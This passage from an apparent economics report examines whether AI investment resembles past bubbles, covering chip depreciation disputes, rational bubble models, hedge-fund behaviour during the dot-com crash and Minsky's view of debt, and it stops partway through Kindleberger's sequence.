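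In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large technology companies of assuming their equipment would stay useful for too long. He argued that two to three years was more realistic because Nvidia was releasing new chips so quickly. He estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating their profits.

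The companies used different estimates of how long their servers would last. Microsoft and Alphabet assumed up to six years. In January 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate from six years to five for some equipment, citing the pace of change in AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said later that year that he had not wanted to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation of chips.

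Nvidia replied that its customers depreciated their chips over four to six years to reflect how long the chips stayed useful, and that chips it had released in 2020 were still in heavy use. Nvidia is right that a chip doesn't become worthless as soon as a better one appears, because owners often move older chips to easier work. But its evidence comes from a shortage, when customers would rent almost anything. In a glut, old chips would be the first to fall idle, since they use the most electricity for each task.

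Falling AI prices can also shorten a chip's useful life. If the price of a token falls by more than half, a chip that produces the same number of tokens brings in less than half as much money. Better software can make up for this by getting more tokens out of old chips. Whether a six-year estimate is right therefore depends on future prices and software, so neither Burry nor Nvidia could prove their case from the age of the chips alone.

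### Whether bubbles leave something useful behind

Some people accept that investors may lose their money on AI and think that society will gain anyway. Jeff Bezos has contrasted financial bubbles with industrial ones, which he considers less harmful and perhaps even good. The economist Carlota Perez developed the best-known version of this idea in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides each technological revolution into two phases:

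1. Installation. Investors pour money into a new technology and its infrastructure, until share prices lose touch with profits and a crash follows.
2. Deployment. Companies spread the technology through the rest of the economy, using what the first phase built, and the benefits reach far more people.

Quinn tested the part of Perez's work on share prices against the bicycle boom and found that it fits well. Demand had jumped, early profits were high, money was easy to borrow, and buyers hoped to resell quickly. This supports Perez's account of how a bubble forms but does not show that the bubble did any good.

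*Kindleberger Cycles* (Morck, 2021) gives a reason why a mania might benefit society even when investors lose money. Research benefits society far more than the company that pays for it, so companies normally do too little, and a mania could make up some of the shortfall. Nordhaus estimates that innovators capture an average of 3.7% of the value they create across the American economy. At that rate, if investors spend $100 billion on a technology and get back only $10 billion, everyone else gains about $260 billion. But this average may greatly overstate the benefits of projects funded at the height of a bubble, such as a third railway between the same two towns.

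Harford put the case for useful bubbles to Quinn, Turner and Odlyzko, who were less enthusiastic. Quinn said that paying for railways through a bubble had left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems, whereas much of Europe had used central planning. Odlyzko called a third railway boom, in the 1860s, "a disaster for investors" and thought it debatable whether society had gained enough to offset their losses.

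These historians have the stronger argument on one point. Britain ended up with railways, but that does not show it needed a bubble to get them. The evidence supports Perez's theory more as a description of what has often happened than as a reason to welcome the next boom.

For AI, much depends on how long the investments stay useful. The railways were still there when the hoped-for profits came in the 1870s, and later internet companies could use fibre that had been unused since the crash. Chips with a working life of six years would have only two left if demand arrived four years late. The buildings, the power connections and the knowledge of how to build better models would last longer, but chips are a large part of what the AI companies have been buying.

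## How prices can crash without anyone having been irrational

A reasonable forecast can turn out badly. Some investors in railways, bicycles and optical fibre relied on forecasts that better arithmetic would have corrected, but investors can lose money without making such mistakes. Suppose a company is testing a new technology, and its shares will be worth $100 if the test succeeds and $10 if it fails. If both are equally likely, investors who care only about the average outcome will pay $55. They will lose 82% of their money and look foolish if the test fails, but they would have gained 82% if it had succeeded.

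A crash therefore doesn't prove that the earlier price was wrong. The steep price rises in Greenwood and colleagues' study look a little like this bet, since about half ended in a crash but the average return matched the market's.

Several economists have built models in which rational investors produce a boom and a bust even though the technology succeeds. The investors in these models make the best possible use of the information available at the time, so the models offer an alternative to the argument that investors misjudge a technology's implications.

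### Why uncertainty can make a share worth more

The formula for the bakery chain's shares also gives the ratio of a share's price to next year's dividend, the cash it pays its owner:

Price / dividend = 1 / (r − g)

If investors require a return of 10% and are certain that dividends will grow by 6% a year forever, the fair price-to-dividend ratio is 25. At 3% growth it would be 14, and at 9% it would be 100. If investors think 3% and 9% are equally likely, their average forecast is still 6%, but the fair ratio is the average of 14 and 100, which is 57. Uncertainty raises the price because fast growth adds much more value than slow growth takes away.

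Suppose investors then learn that growth will be 6%. The ratio drops from 57 to 25, so the price falls by 56%, even though the average growth forecast hasn't changed. These investors had ruled out 6%, but if they had thought 3%, 6% and 9% equally likely, the ratio would have started at 46, and the same news would have cut the price by 46%.

Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, used this effect to argue that Nasdaq shares were not necessarily overpriced at their peak. Many of the companies paid no dividends, so the two economists used book value instead, the accounting value of what a company owns minus what it owes. On 10 March 2000, Nasdaq companies were selling for 8.55 times their book value.

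In one of their calculations, investors require shares in general to return 3 percentage points a year more than safe bonds. They also expect Nasdaq companies to earn 3 points a year more on book value than companies on the older New York exchanges, until competition ends the advantage after an average of 20 years. Nasdaq should have sold for 4.87 times book value if investors were certain about the size of that earnings advantage, and for 8.55 times if they were unsure, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of 3.38 points.

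Someone could justify almost any price by choosing the right amount of uncertainty, so Pástor and Veronesi checked the amount they used against Nasdaq's price swings. The less investors know, the more each piece of news should move the price. The model gives a yearly volatility of 47% with an uncertainty of 3.38 points, but only 25% with no uncertainty. Nasdaq's actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over the year.

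These assumptions are optimistic but not absurd for Nasdaq as a whole. They imply a 1% chance that its companies would average a return of more than 25% a year on book value for 20 years. American drug companies had averaged that return for 45 years.

The weakest internet companies are harder to explain. For every dollar of book value, Amazon lost $1.26 in 1999 and Priceline, an online travel agency, lost $2.64. To account for both their share prices and their volatility, investors must have expected each company to out-earn older companies by about 10 percentage points a year, over a period averaging 15 years. Amazon did eventually become very profitable, but all 12 of the companies that Pástor and Veronesi examined closely survived the crash, and companies that failed, such as eToys, would have been a harder test of their explanation.

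The simple formula also depends heavily on unlikely successes. In the example above, the chance of 9% growth accounts for 50 of the 57. In Pástor and Veronesi's illustration, a required return of 20% and an average growth forecast of about 13% justify a ratio of 50, but the forecasts run up to 19.99%, where the formula gives a ratio in the thousands. Their full model avoids this problem by letting competition end the unusual profits. The check against volatility has a different weakness, since speculators could also have made prices swing wildly.

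They attribute the crash to bad news about profits, not to a fall in uncertainty as the worked example suggests. Holding Nasdaq's expected advantage at 2 points, they find that uncertainty rose from about 3 points at the end of 2000 to about 4 at the end of 2001, while prices were falling. Nasdaq companies' return on book value fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000 and about −20% in 2001. Investors who were very unsure would have revised their forecasts a lot after one bad year, cutting the expected advantage from 3 points to 0.9.

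This resembles the misjudged-implications argument in that investors counted on profits that never came, but here their forecast was reasonable when they made it. Pástor and Veronesi claim only that the prices do not prove investors were irrational, not that investors were fully rational. Unlike the misjudged-implications argument, their model also predicts that the shares with the highest prices relative to book value should usually have the largest price swings. They found this pattern among 2,691 Nasdaq companies, with a correlation of 0.53 between volatility in 2000 and a measure of the uncertainty needed to justify each company's price.

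Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the idea to AI and concludes that price-earnings ratios will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Share prices need not crash as a result. If a company's ratio halves while its profit triples, its share price rises by 50%.

### When success makes the whole economy riskier

In a later model, shares in a new technology fall because the technology is succeeding. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, describe a process that works roughly like this:

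1. A few companies try the technology on a small scale. Nobody knows how productive it will be, and most new technologies never spread.
2. The results are good, so investors expect higher profits and bid up the shares. A disappointment would hurt only these few companies, and people who own many kinds of shares would hardly notice it.
3. It becomes more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. A disappointment would then reduce profits everywhere, so the shares would do badly just when investors were losing money on everything else.
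4. Investors require a higher return for taking that risk, which reduces the present value of future profits. At first the better profits matter more, but as adoption approaches, the higher required return matters more and prices fall.
5. The economy adopts the technology. Share prices reach their lowest point, and productivity starts to rise.

Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, its dividend will grow by 5% a year, and investors require a return of 8%. The share is worth 1 / (0.08 − 0.05), or about $33. A successful trial then raises next year's dividend to $1.20, but it also convinces investors that every industry will depend on the technology, so they now require 10%. The share is now worth 1.20 / (0.10 − 0.05), or $24, so the good news has reduced its price by 28%.

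Nobody in Pástor and Veronesi's model expects prices to fall. Across 50,000 simulated histories, investors on average earned the return they had required. The economy adopted the technology in only about 2% of those histories, and the boom and bust appeared when Pástor and Veronesi looked at that 2% alone. People who study only railways and the internet are likewise looking only at technologies that were adopted.

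The model makes several predictions that do not follow from the argument about misjudgement. As adoption approaches, shares in the new technology should move more closely with the rest of the market, and other shares should become more volatile too. After the crash, productivity should grow faster.

The internet years fit this explanation well. In 1997 the Nasdaq tended to move by about 1% when shares on the older exchanges moved by 1%, and by mid-2002 it tended to move by about 2%. The volatility of shares on the older exchanges also rose, from 8% in 1995 to 21% at the end of 2002. Growth in a broad measure of American productivity rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005.

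Pástor and Veronesi also studied American railroads before the Civil War. The country's track grew from 23 miles in 1830 to 2,808 in 1840, but waterways still carried most freight in the late 1840s, so it was far from obvious that railroads would overtake them. Share prices fell before and during 1857, soon after railroads began expanding west of the Mississippi, and railroad shares fell the most. Railroad shares had moved increasingly with the market during the 1850s, but did so less after 1857. The model predicts this pattern if the economy adopted railroads around 1857, but a banking panic that year would also have unsettled all shares.

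The most serious objection is that the result may depend on a simplification in the main version of the model, where the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on a date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely outcome from "never" to "now", so the required return jumps. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, ran the original computer code and found that when people can adopt the technology at any time, the required return rises gradually and share prices never fall. Pástor and Veronesi had said that the choice of date made little difference, but for the flexible version they reported only the ratio of price to book value, which falls because book value grows faster than the price. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a bust only with assumptions they considered implausible.

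They also tested the model's most distinctive prediction, that prices fall while profits are still improving. During the dot-com crash, profits fell along with prices, as Pástor and Veronesi's own earlier paper had shown. Together, these two findings are strong evidence against this explanation of the crash, even though it correctly predicts the changes in volatility and productivity.

There was no sign of it in AI shares either. Prices and profits rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. One survey that Gutierrez and Ready cite found that about 70% of companies were actively bringing AI into their work, so by then prices should have started falling while profits rose. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, this is unlikely to be the reason, though they admit that nobody can measure the odds of adoption precisely.

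### Growth that stops at an unknown limit

*Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira, 1997) starts from the fact that nobody knows how long growth will last. Each year that growth continues, investors reasonably conclude that it will end later than they had thought, and the share price rises. When growth stops, the price drops at once because it included the value of expected growth that will no longer happen.

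Suppose a share has just paid a dividend of $1, investors require a return of 10%, and dividends are growing by 10% a year. Each year there is a 10% chance that growth will stop for good. If it stops, the share will pay $1 a year forever and be worth $10. If it continues, both the dividend and the price will be 10% higher next year. The fair price today, P, is the average of the two outcomes, discounted by one year:

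P = [0.9 × 1.10 × (1 + P) + 0.1 × (1 + 10)] / 1.10

The price starts at $19. If growth stops the next year, the price falls by 47%, to $10, though the company still pays out as much as before. If growth instead lasts ten years, the price climbs to about $49 and then falls to about $26. This is still above the original $19, and Zeira considers it typical of booms and crashes that prices end up higher than they began.

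The record on that point is mixed. At its lowest, in October 2002, the Nasdaq was still above its early 1995 level, but it had lost everything it had gained since August 1996. Zeira also cites 1929, but acknowledges that the example fits only the immediate crash. By 1932, the Dow had fallen 89% from its peak.

Zeira's model can produce a fall of 78%, as large as the Nasdaq's, without extreme assumptions. Investors would have to expect about 36 more years of growth at 10%, but only about eight at 20%. A stronger objection is that profits in the model only level off, whereas those of Nasdaq companies collapsed. The model also assumes that investors recognise the end of growth immediately. If they needed several quarters to be sure, the price would fall gradually instead of all at once.

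Unlike the argument about misjudgement, Zeira's model predicts a crash when the good news ends, even if no bad news follows. It also applies to booms that have nothing to do with technology. If a change in the law lets new investors into the stock market and nobody knows how many there are, prices rise until the last of them has arrived and then fall. Zeira notes that Chile began to free its financial markets in 1974. Adjusted for inflation, its share prices rose tenfold between the end of 1975 and June 1980, then lost about 60% by early 1983.

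Other economists have applied similar reasoning to an industry that builds ahead of demand. In Barbarino and Jovanovic (2007), in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes*, nobody knows how large a new market is until the industry has built too much capacity to serve it. Most new markets stay small, but a few become enormous. Suppose that all markets reach one million customers, half reach two million, a third reach three million, and so on. The chance that the next million customers exist then depends on how many there are already:

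| Customers so far | Chance of at least one million more |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% |
| 4 million | 80% |
| 9 million | 90% |

Each time the industry expands and finds enough customers, investors have good reason to be more confident about the next expansion. They therefore pay more and more for each unit of capacity, even if it earns no more than before. In the model, share prices rise only if capacity also costs more when the industry builds faster, because otherwise new companies would keep entering and hold prices flat. Share prices crash when capacity exceeds demand.

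Barbarino and Jovanovic fitted the model to American telecommunications companies from the early 1970s to 1999. The model matched the general shape of the boom but underestimated the growth of the late 1990s. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that capacity is worth nothing after a crash, so the model wrongly implies that telecommunications shares would have stayed at zero.

Barbarino and Jovanovic also conclude, surprisingly, that the industry built too slowly. Each company that expands helps to reveal the size of the market, but its competitors benefit from that information without sharing the expense, so companies build less than would be best for everyone. This is hard to reconcile with the dark fibre. They measured capacity by sales, which would not have included unlit fibre. In their model, companies learn the market's limit as soon as they pass it, but telecommunications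 companies kept building when they were already using only a small part of their networks.

Another difficulty is that in Barbarino and Jovanovic's model, a crash becomes less likely as the boom goes on, whereas Greenwood and colleagues found that crashes were more common after larger rises in share prices. The risk of a crash in the model depends on the size of the market, which is different from the rise in share prices, but the two increase together in the model.

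### A bubble that everyone expects to end

In the models above, the price never exceeds the fundamental value that investors could reasonably have estimated. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2026) describes a rational bubble, in which buyers knowingly pay more than this value. Unlike in most earlier models of this kind, the bubble is the only possible outcome, and a change in the technology ends it.

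The bubble begins because a new general-purpose technology helps some people more than others. An advanced AI model, for example, might first make researchers and programmers more productive and help with routine work only later. Economists call these benefits spillovers, because knowledge one company creates also raises productivity elsewhere. While the spillovers are uneven, workers' pay grows faster than the dividends on each share. Young workers save part of their pay by buying shares, so share prices rise with pay and grow faster than dividends.

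Suppose young workers earn $80 between them and put a quarter of it into shares. The shares are worth $20, and if they pay $1 in dividends, the price-dividend ratio is 20. If wages grow by 5% a year and dividends by 2%, the ratio will be about 36 after 20 years. Shareholders get more and more of their return from selling to the next generation rather than from dividends.

Each year there is some chance that the technology will mature. If it does, the spillovers weaken and even out, pay and dividends start to grow at the same rate, and the share price drops to its fundamental value. Everyone knows this will happen, but nobody knows when. If they knew the date, nobody would buy just before it, so nobody would buy the year before that either, and the bubble could never start. A lower chance of collapse makes the bubble last longer on average, but it exists whatever that chance is.

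Everyone in this kind of bubble already agrees that prices are too high, so warnings would change nothing. Unlike in the argument about misjudgement, the burst does not correct a mistake. The bubble also has a lasting benefit, because founders can sell shares in new companies at bubble prices. This draws skilled people into research, and the knowledge they create stays productive after the collapse.

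The result depends on demanding assumptions. Companies must find it hard to replace knowledge-intensive work with other work, which Hirano and colleagues say the evidence supports. People must also be unusually willing to take risks. On the standard scale of risk aversion, the bubble requires a value below one, while Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 paper uses four. Hirano and colleagues do not explain what makes a technology mature, so their model cannot predict when a crash will come.

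The dot-com crash also fits the model poorly. In the main version, shares are always worth a fixed fraction of workers' pay, so the stock market can halve only if pay halves too. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value between March 2000 and October 2002, but American pay did not fall by anywhere near as much. Weaker spillovers should also have slowed productivity growth, but Pástor and Veronesi's figures show that it sped up after the crash.

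### What each explanation would look for in AI

These explanations differ most in what happens to profits when share prices fall. The table shows what to expect under each if AI shares crashed.

| Explanation | AI companies' profits as prices fall | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty had raised prices | Disappointing, or merely average | The most volatile shares fall furthest |
| Adoption makes the whole economy riskier | Still rising | AI shares move more closely with the rest of the market, and productivity growth speeds up afterwards |
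| Growth reaches an unknown limit | Level off, or collapse if the industry has built too much | Customers stop adding work, and chips sit idle |
| Spillovers weaken | Not decisive | Share prices had outgrown dividends for years, and pay and output fall sharply |
| Investors misjudged the implications | Lower or later than expected | Public evidence had already contradicted the forecasts |

The last row matters because disappointing profits alone cannot show whether investors made a mistake or had bad luck. In all the rational models, investors use the information available to them. Many telecommunications investors did not, and kept believing that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days even though published figures already contradicted this. Reasonable uncertainty can explain why investors paid a lot for Yahoo, but not this belief.

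Nobody can check forecasts of demand for AI against existing records the way people could with optical fibre. If AI shares lost most of their value because demand fell short, it would be harder to show that investors should have known better.

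## Why investors ride a bubble they recognise, and what makes them sell

Some people bought internet shares knowing they were overpriced. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for the financier George Soros, thought technology shares were overvalued and held them anyway. Asked later why he hadn't sold sooner, he compared the market to a baseball game, which normally has nine innings: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Ordinary investors could think the same way. Many of the Americans Gallup surveyed around the peak considered the market overvalued but did not expect it to correct quickly.

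If enough investors were like this, the bubble may have burst because people who already knew prices were too high sold at the same time, rather than because investors discovered a mistake.

### A bubble that nobody can end alone

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) built the best-known model of this idea in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a paper that shares its title with Goldfarb and Kirsch's later book. It has two groups of investors, whom we can call believers and professionals, and works like this:

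1. A new technology raises profits, and share prices grow quickly for good reason.
2. At some unknown date, fundamental value stops keeping up. The price keeps growing because the believers expect a "new economy" to last forever.
3. The professionals notice the overpricing one after another. None of them knows whether they are among the first to notice or the last.
4. The believers have enough money to buy the shares of some professionals, but not of all. Once enough professionals have sold, the price drops to fundamental value.
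5. Each professional waits for a while after noticing, because those who sell early miss the growth and those who sell late take the loss.

A professional should stay in the market as long as:

chance of a burst this month < extra growth this month / bubble's share of the price

Suppose the price is growing 2 percentage points a month faster than money in a savings account. If the bubble makes up 20% of the price, staying invested is worthwhile until the chance of a burst reaches about 10% a month. If the bubble makes up 40%, the limit is about 5%.

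The chance of a burst depends on how far apart in time professionals notice the overpricing. Suppose it takes 24 months for enough of them to notice, and the overpricing is equally likely to have begun at any time. A professional who is about to sell and sees that the bubble has not burst would put the chance of a burst in the next month at about 1 in 24. Professionals therefore hold on until the bubble makes up 0.02 / (1/24), or 48%, of the price, which means each waits almost nine months after noticing. If it took only 12 months for enough of them to notice, the bubble would burst when it made up 24% of the price, so a wider spread in when they notice allows a larger bubble.

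After 24 months, enough professionals know about the bubble to end it, but they don't know that enough others know. They would need another 24 months to learn this, and the bubble would have burst by then. As in Hirano and colleagues' model, the bubble can survive because nobody knows its final day.

A public event can prompt professionals to sell on the same day, even if it reveals nothing about what the shares are worth. A date that everyone knows in advance does not work, because each professional would try to sell just before the others. The bubble can also survive the selling if too few professionals have noticed it. Those who sold then learn that it began later than they had feared, so they buy back their shares, and the bubble is less likely to burst for a while.

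The model cannot predict which event will prompt investors to sell together. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that the possible signals are unlimited and that the ones traders follow change over time. Traders watched America's trade figures in the 1980s and Alan Greenspan's statements in the late 1990s. After any crash, someone can find an event that might have coordinated the selling, so records of what professionals bought and sold are a better test of the theory.

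### What hedge funds did

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds that can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. Large ones must report their holdings of American shares to the US financial regulator every quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, used these reports to follow 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales.

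In the third quarter of 1999 the managers raised technology's share of their holdings from 16% to 29%, just before the last surge in prices. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, technology made up 31% of their holdings, compared with 21% of the market as a whole. The reports leave out bets on falling prices, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also examined how hedge funds' monthly returns moved with technology shares. They found no sign that such bets had cancelled out the holdings.

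The managers' timing suggests that they were less carried away than everyone else. On average, they owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling after that. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while their other holdings showed no such advantage. The record covers only twelve quarters, so luck may explain part of this. The managers were better at timing their exits from individual companies than from the sector as a whole, since they still had so much invested in technology when the sector peaked.

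Two of the largest firms show the risks of riding the bubble and of staying out. Soros's firm bet too soon, in early 1999, that the bubble would burst. It then raised technology from less than 20% of its shareholdings to about 60% in the third quarter, and its Quantum Fund attracted new money until prices fell. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the fund, resigned in April 2000. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management held almost no technology shares, and clients withdrew about a quarter of the assets of one of its main funds in the last three months of 1999. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that Tiger would close. The withdrawals had given Tiger's managers a reason to ride the bubble that didn't depend on when other professionals would sell.

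Hedge funds were too small to have inflated the bubble alone, since those in the study owned only about 0.3% of all American shares. Griffin, Harris and colleagues studied a much wider range of investors in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*. Between 1997 and March 2000, institutions such as mutual funds and investment advisers bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did. When prices began to fall in March 2000, institutions sold heavily while individuals bought faster. This fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, which predicts that professionals will sell to people who still believe in the boom.

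### Why sceptics could not push prices down

Investors who owned no internet shares could bet against them by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. But internet shares were hard to borrow. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson found that in February 2000, 46% of internet shares were among the 10% of all shares that were hardest to borrow.

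There were also few shares to trade. An internet company typically sold about a fifth of its shares in its initial public offering, and insiders agreed not to sell the rest during a lock-up period, usually six months. Schultz (2006) calculated in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares* that about 3% of an average internet company's shares changed hands each day before the peak. That was about 15% of the shares the public could trade, so buyers held a share for an average of seven trading days. This suggests that much of the demand came from people who hoped to resell, although a minority of very active traders could produce the same average.

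The clearest proof that some prices were wrong comes from 3Com, which made networking equipment, and its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold 5% of Palm to the public and said it would give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145 (1.525 × $95.06), but it closed at $81.81.

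Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, calculated that investors were valuing the rest of 3Com at about −$22 billion, although it was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Fama's objection has little force here, because anyone could see that the two prices contradicted each other without forecasting Palm's profits. Newspapers reported the anomaly the next day, but it lasted for months. The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and short Palm, but shorting Palm was very expensive or impossible.

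A trader who could borrow Palm shares cheaply could have made money without coordinating with other traders or guessing when they would sell, because 3Com had said roughly when it would hand over the shares. The episode is therefore evidence that limits on short selling can keep a price too high, but not for the timing game. Some buyers must also have been making a mistake, since the cost of shorting, as Lamont and Thaler note, explains why nobody corrected Palm's price but not why anyone paid it.

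### The sequence of events in 1999 and 2000

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75% to 6.5%. The Nasdaq gained more than 80% between the first increase and its peak, which came after the fourth increase.

The supply of internet shares was growing quickly by then. Schultz estimates that lock-ups ended on shares worth more than $200 billion between December 1999 and March 2000. Internet companies and their owners also sold $9.7 billion of shares in public offerings in February, more than in any other month of the boom.

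The Nasdaq reached its record on Friday 10 March and began to fall the following Monday. On 20 March the financial weekly Barron's published "Burning Up", an article based on a study of 207 internet companies. The study estimated that at least 51 of them would run out of cash within a year. The Nasdaq fell by about 4% that day, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates again the next day, but by 24 March the index was back within 2% of its record.

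Over the weekend of 1 and 2 April, talks to settle the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft collapsed. The Nasdaq fell almost 8% on Monday 3 April, and after trading closed, a judge ruled that Microsoft had broken competition law. On 14 April the government reported higher inflation than investors had expected, and the Nasdaq fell almost 10%, bringing its loss for the week to 25%. Internet shares did much worse, losing 58%, or almost $700 billion, between 10 March and 17 April, according to Schultz.

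The selling came in waves for another two and a half years, with large recoveries in between.

| Fall in the Nasdaq | Size | Recovery that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March to 23 May 2000 | 37% | 35% by 17 July 2000 |
| 17 July 2000 to 4 April 2001 | 62% | 41% by 22 May 2001 |
| 22 May to 21 September 2001 | 38% | 45% by 4 January 2002 |
| 4 January to 9 October 2002 | 46% | The lasting recovery began |

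In the autumn of 2000, large technology companies such as Intel warned of disappointing sales. A recession began in March 2001, terrorists attacked New York and Washington that September, and in 2002 WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud.

### How much any single trigger explains

Higher interest rates can explain only part of the fall. Adding the full rise of 1.75 percentage points to a required return of 10% would have cut the present value of a profit due in 15 years by 21%, but the Nasdaq lost 78%. The Federal Reserve then cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, but the index kept falling.

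Ofek and Richardson argue that a flood of shares onto the market burst the bubble. Insiders and venture capitalists were probably less optimistic than the public, and they could sell once their lock-ups expired. In the five days up to the end of a lock-up, a company's shares fell on average 4.1% relative to other internet shares, and over six months they fell by as much as 33%. By the summer of 2000, lock-ups had ended on almost $300 billion of shares. In their account, this selling overwhelmed the optimists, and falling prices then drove away people who had been buying only because prices were rising.

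Schultz tested this by comparing companies during the crash. Shares still under lock-up lost 61%, about the same as shares whose lock-ups were just ending. Shares whose lock-ups had ended months earlier lost 54%. If new supply had caused the crash, the shares still under lock-up should have done best. He also estimates that the fall in the whole stock market, to which internet shares were very sensitive, accounted for 42 percentage points of their 58% loss. Lock-ups accounted for 13 points at most, and for almost none in some of his estimates.

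Schultz has the better evidence about those five weeks, though it does not explain why the whole market fell. His evidence is also less conclusive for the months before, when a gradual increase in supply might have slowed the rise without affecting any particular day. He notes that investors could have bet against the internet sector cheaply through options, contracts that can pay out when prices fall, so the high prices cannot be fully explained by how hard it was to borrow shares either.

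The Barron's article and the Microsoft case fit Abreu and Brunnermeier's idea of a public event better. The article used figures from companies' published accounts, so a careful investor could have known them already. Some internet companies competed with Microsoft and might have gained from its legal trouble, but internet shares fell 10.6% on 3 April, more than the Nasdaq did. However, the theory does not explain why the Microsoft case started a lasting fall when the article had failed to do so two weeks earlier.

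The trigger of a crash determines when it happens, while the underlying cause determines how far prices fall. If a share in the bakery chain is worth $20 and sells for $30, a crash will take $10 off the price whether a newspaper article or a court ruling starts it. Triggers and causes overlap somewhat. A rise in interest rates can start the selling and also lower the fundamental value, and a late trigger gives the bubble more time to grow.

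The events of spring 2000 could not have determined how far the Nasdaq fell. By 14 April it had lost 1,727 points, or 44% of its eventual loss. The rest came over the next two and a half years, as profits collapsed. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model plausibly explains the sudden falls in April, but not the later losses, because prices in the model reach fundamental value at once.

Prices may have fallen too far. Franke and Löffler (2018), in *A Long-Run Performance Perspective on the Technology Bubble*, followed internet and technology shares from March 2000 and found no conclusive evidence that they did worse than their risk would predict. They suggest that later cash flows did not justify the drop. As Fama would point out, their result depends on a model of what return that risk should earn, and weak evidence of overpricing does not prove that the March 2000 prices were right. Still, the result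 is a reason not to assume that shares had been overpriced by the full amount they later fell.

### The reply that the mistake still comes first

People who blame misjudged implications can accept almost all of this. The professionals in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model can ride a bubble only because the believers keep buying, and their profits come from the believers' losses. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that the believers exist and leave the reasons to other researchers. They say that professionals in past booms understood that the economic effects would take a long time and that few of the companies would survive. The believers misjudged both the timing and who would profit.

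This reply is convincing about the size of the bubble. Without a mistaken belief, or some other reason to overpay, there would have been no gap for the professionals to exploit. But it also weakens the original argument. The error need not be widely shared, as long as the people who make it have enough money to absorb the early selling. And the burst need not begin with a correction, because the believers can still be wrong when prices fall. Griffin and colleagues found that individuals bought faster as institutions sold, which suggests that this happened in March 2000. Many believers probably changed their minds afterwards because of falling prices and poor profits.

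### When people openly call AI a bubble

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a bubble can survive even when everyone is talking about it, because investors who know that a price is too high may not know when others will sell. Nvidia's shares kept climbing after Sam Altman said in 2025 that he believed there was an AI bubble. If AI shares were overpriced at the time, some of their owners may have agreed with him and expected to sell before others did.

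Public warnings could still matter if they convinced investors that everyone else was convinced too. But warnings about AI have come alongside equally public denials, and the model's bubbles grow largest when disagreement is wide. Warnings that come too early may also make investors more confident. Nvidia's recovery from the DeepSeek scare looks like what follows a failed attack on a bubble, although investors may have decided that cheaper AI was good for Nvidia.

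The theory also makes prices and opinions harder to interpret. Professional investors may hold AI shares at high prices without believing in them, since a manager who sells too soon may lose clients, as Tiger did. Widespread talk of a bubble isn't proof of one, because people would also talk that way during a boom that turned out to be justified. Pessimists have also had no simple way to short a model developer before it listed, and Anthropic did not list until November 2026. American AI shares were falling that month, but the timing of Anthropic's share sale is not evidence of how far they were above their fundamental value.

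## Debt and suppliers that finance their own customers

A bursting bubble does far more damage when people have bought with borrowed money. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million, and the data centre's value then falls to $60 million. If the company paid from its savings, it loses $40 million and nobody else loses anything. If it put in $20 million and borrowed the rest, it loses the full $20 million and its lenders are short by another $20 million. They may then lend less to everyone, including businesses that have nothing to do with data centres.

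Debt also limits how long a company can wait for a profit. An owner with no debts can wait ten years, but a borrower who owes interest from the first year may go bankrupt before the profit arrives.

### Minsky, Kindleberger and the bubble triangle

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that good times encourage riskier borrowing. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he sorted borrowers by how they expect to pay. Suppose a company has borrowed $1 billion, and each year it must pay $80 million of interest and repay $200 million of the loan:

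| Yearly cash from the business | Minsky's term | How the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Hedge finance | It covers the interest and the repayments |
| $100 million | Speculative finance | It covers the interest but must borrow again to make the repayments |
| $50 million | Ponzi finance | It must borrow or sell assets even to pay the interest |

When few borrowers have failed for years, lenders relax their standards, and more companies end up in the second and third rows. Those companies depend on new loans or rising asset prices, so even a short pause in lending can force many of them to sell assets at once.

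The historian Charles Kindleberger built on Minsky's work in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), which describes a common sequence:

1. Displacement. An invention or some other shock changes where people expect to make money.
2. Boom. Lending grows and prices rise.
3. Euphoria. People buy in order to resell, and newcomers join them.
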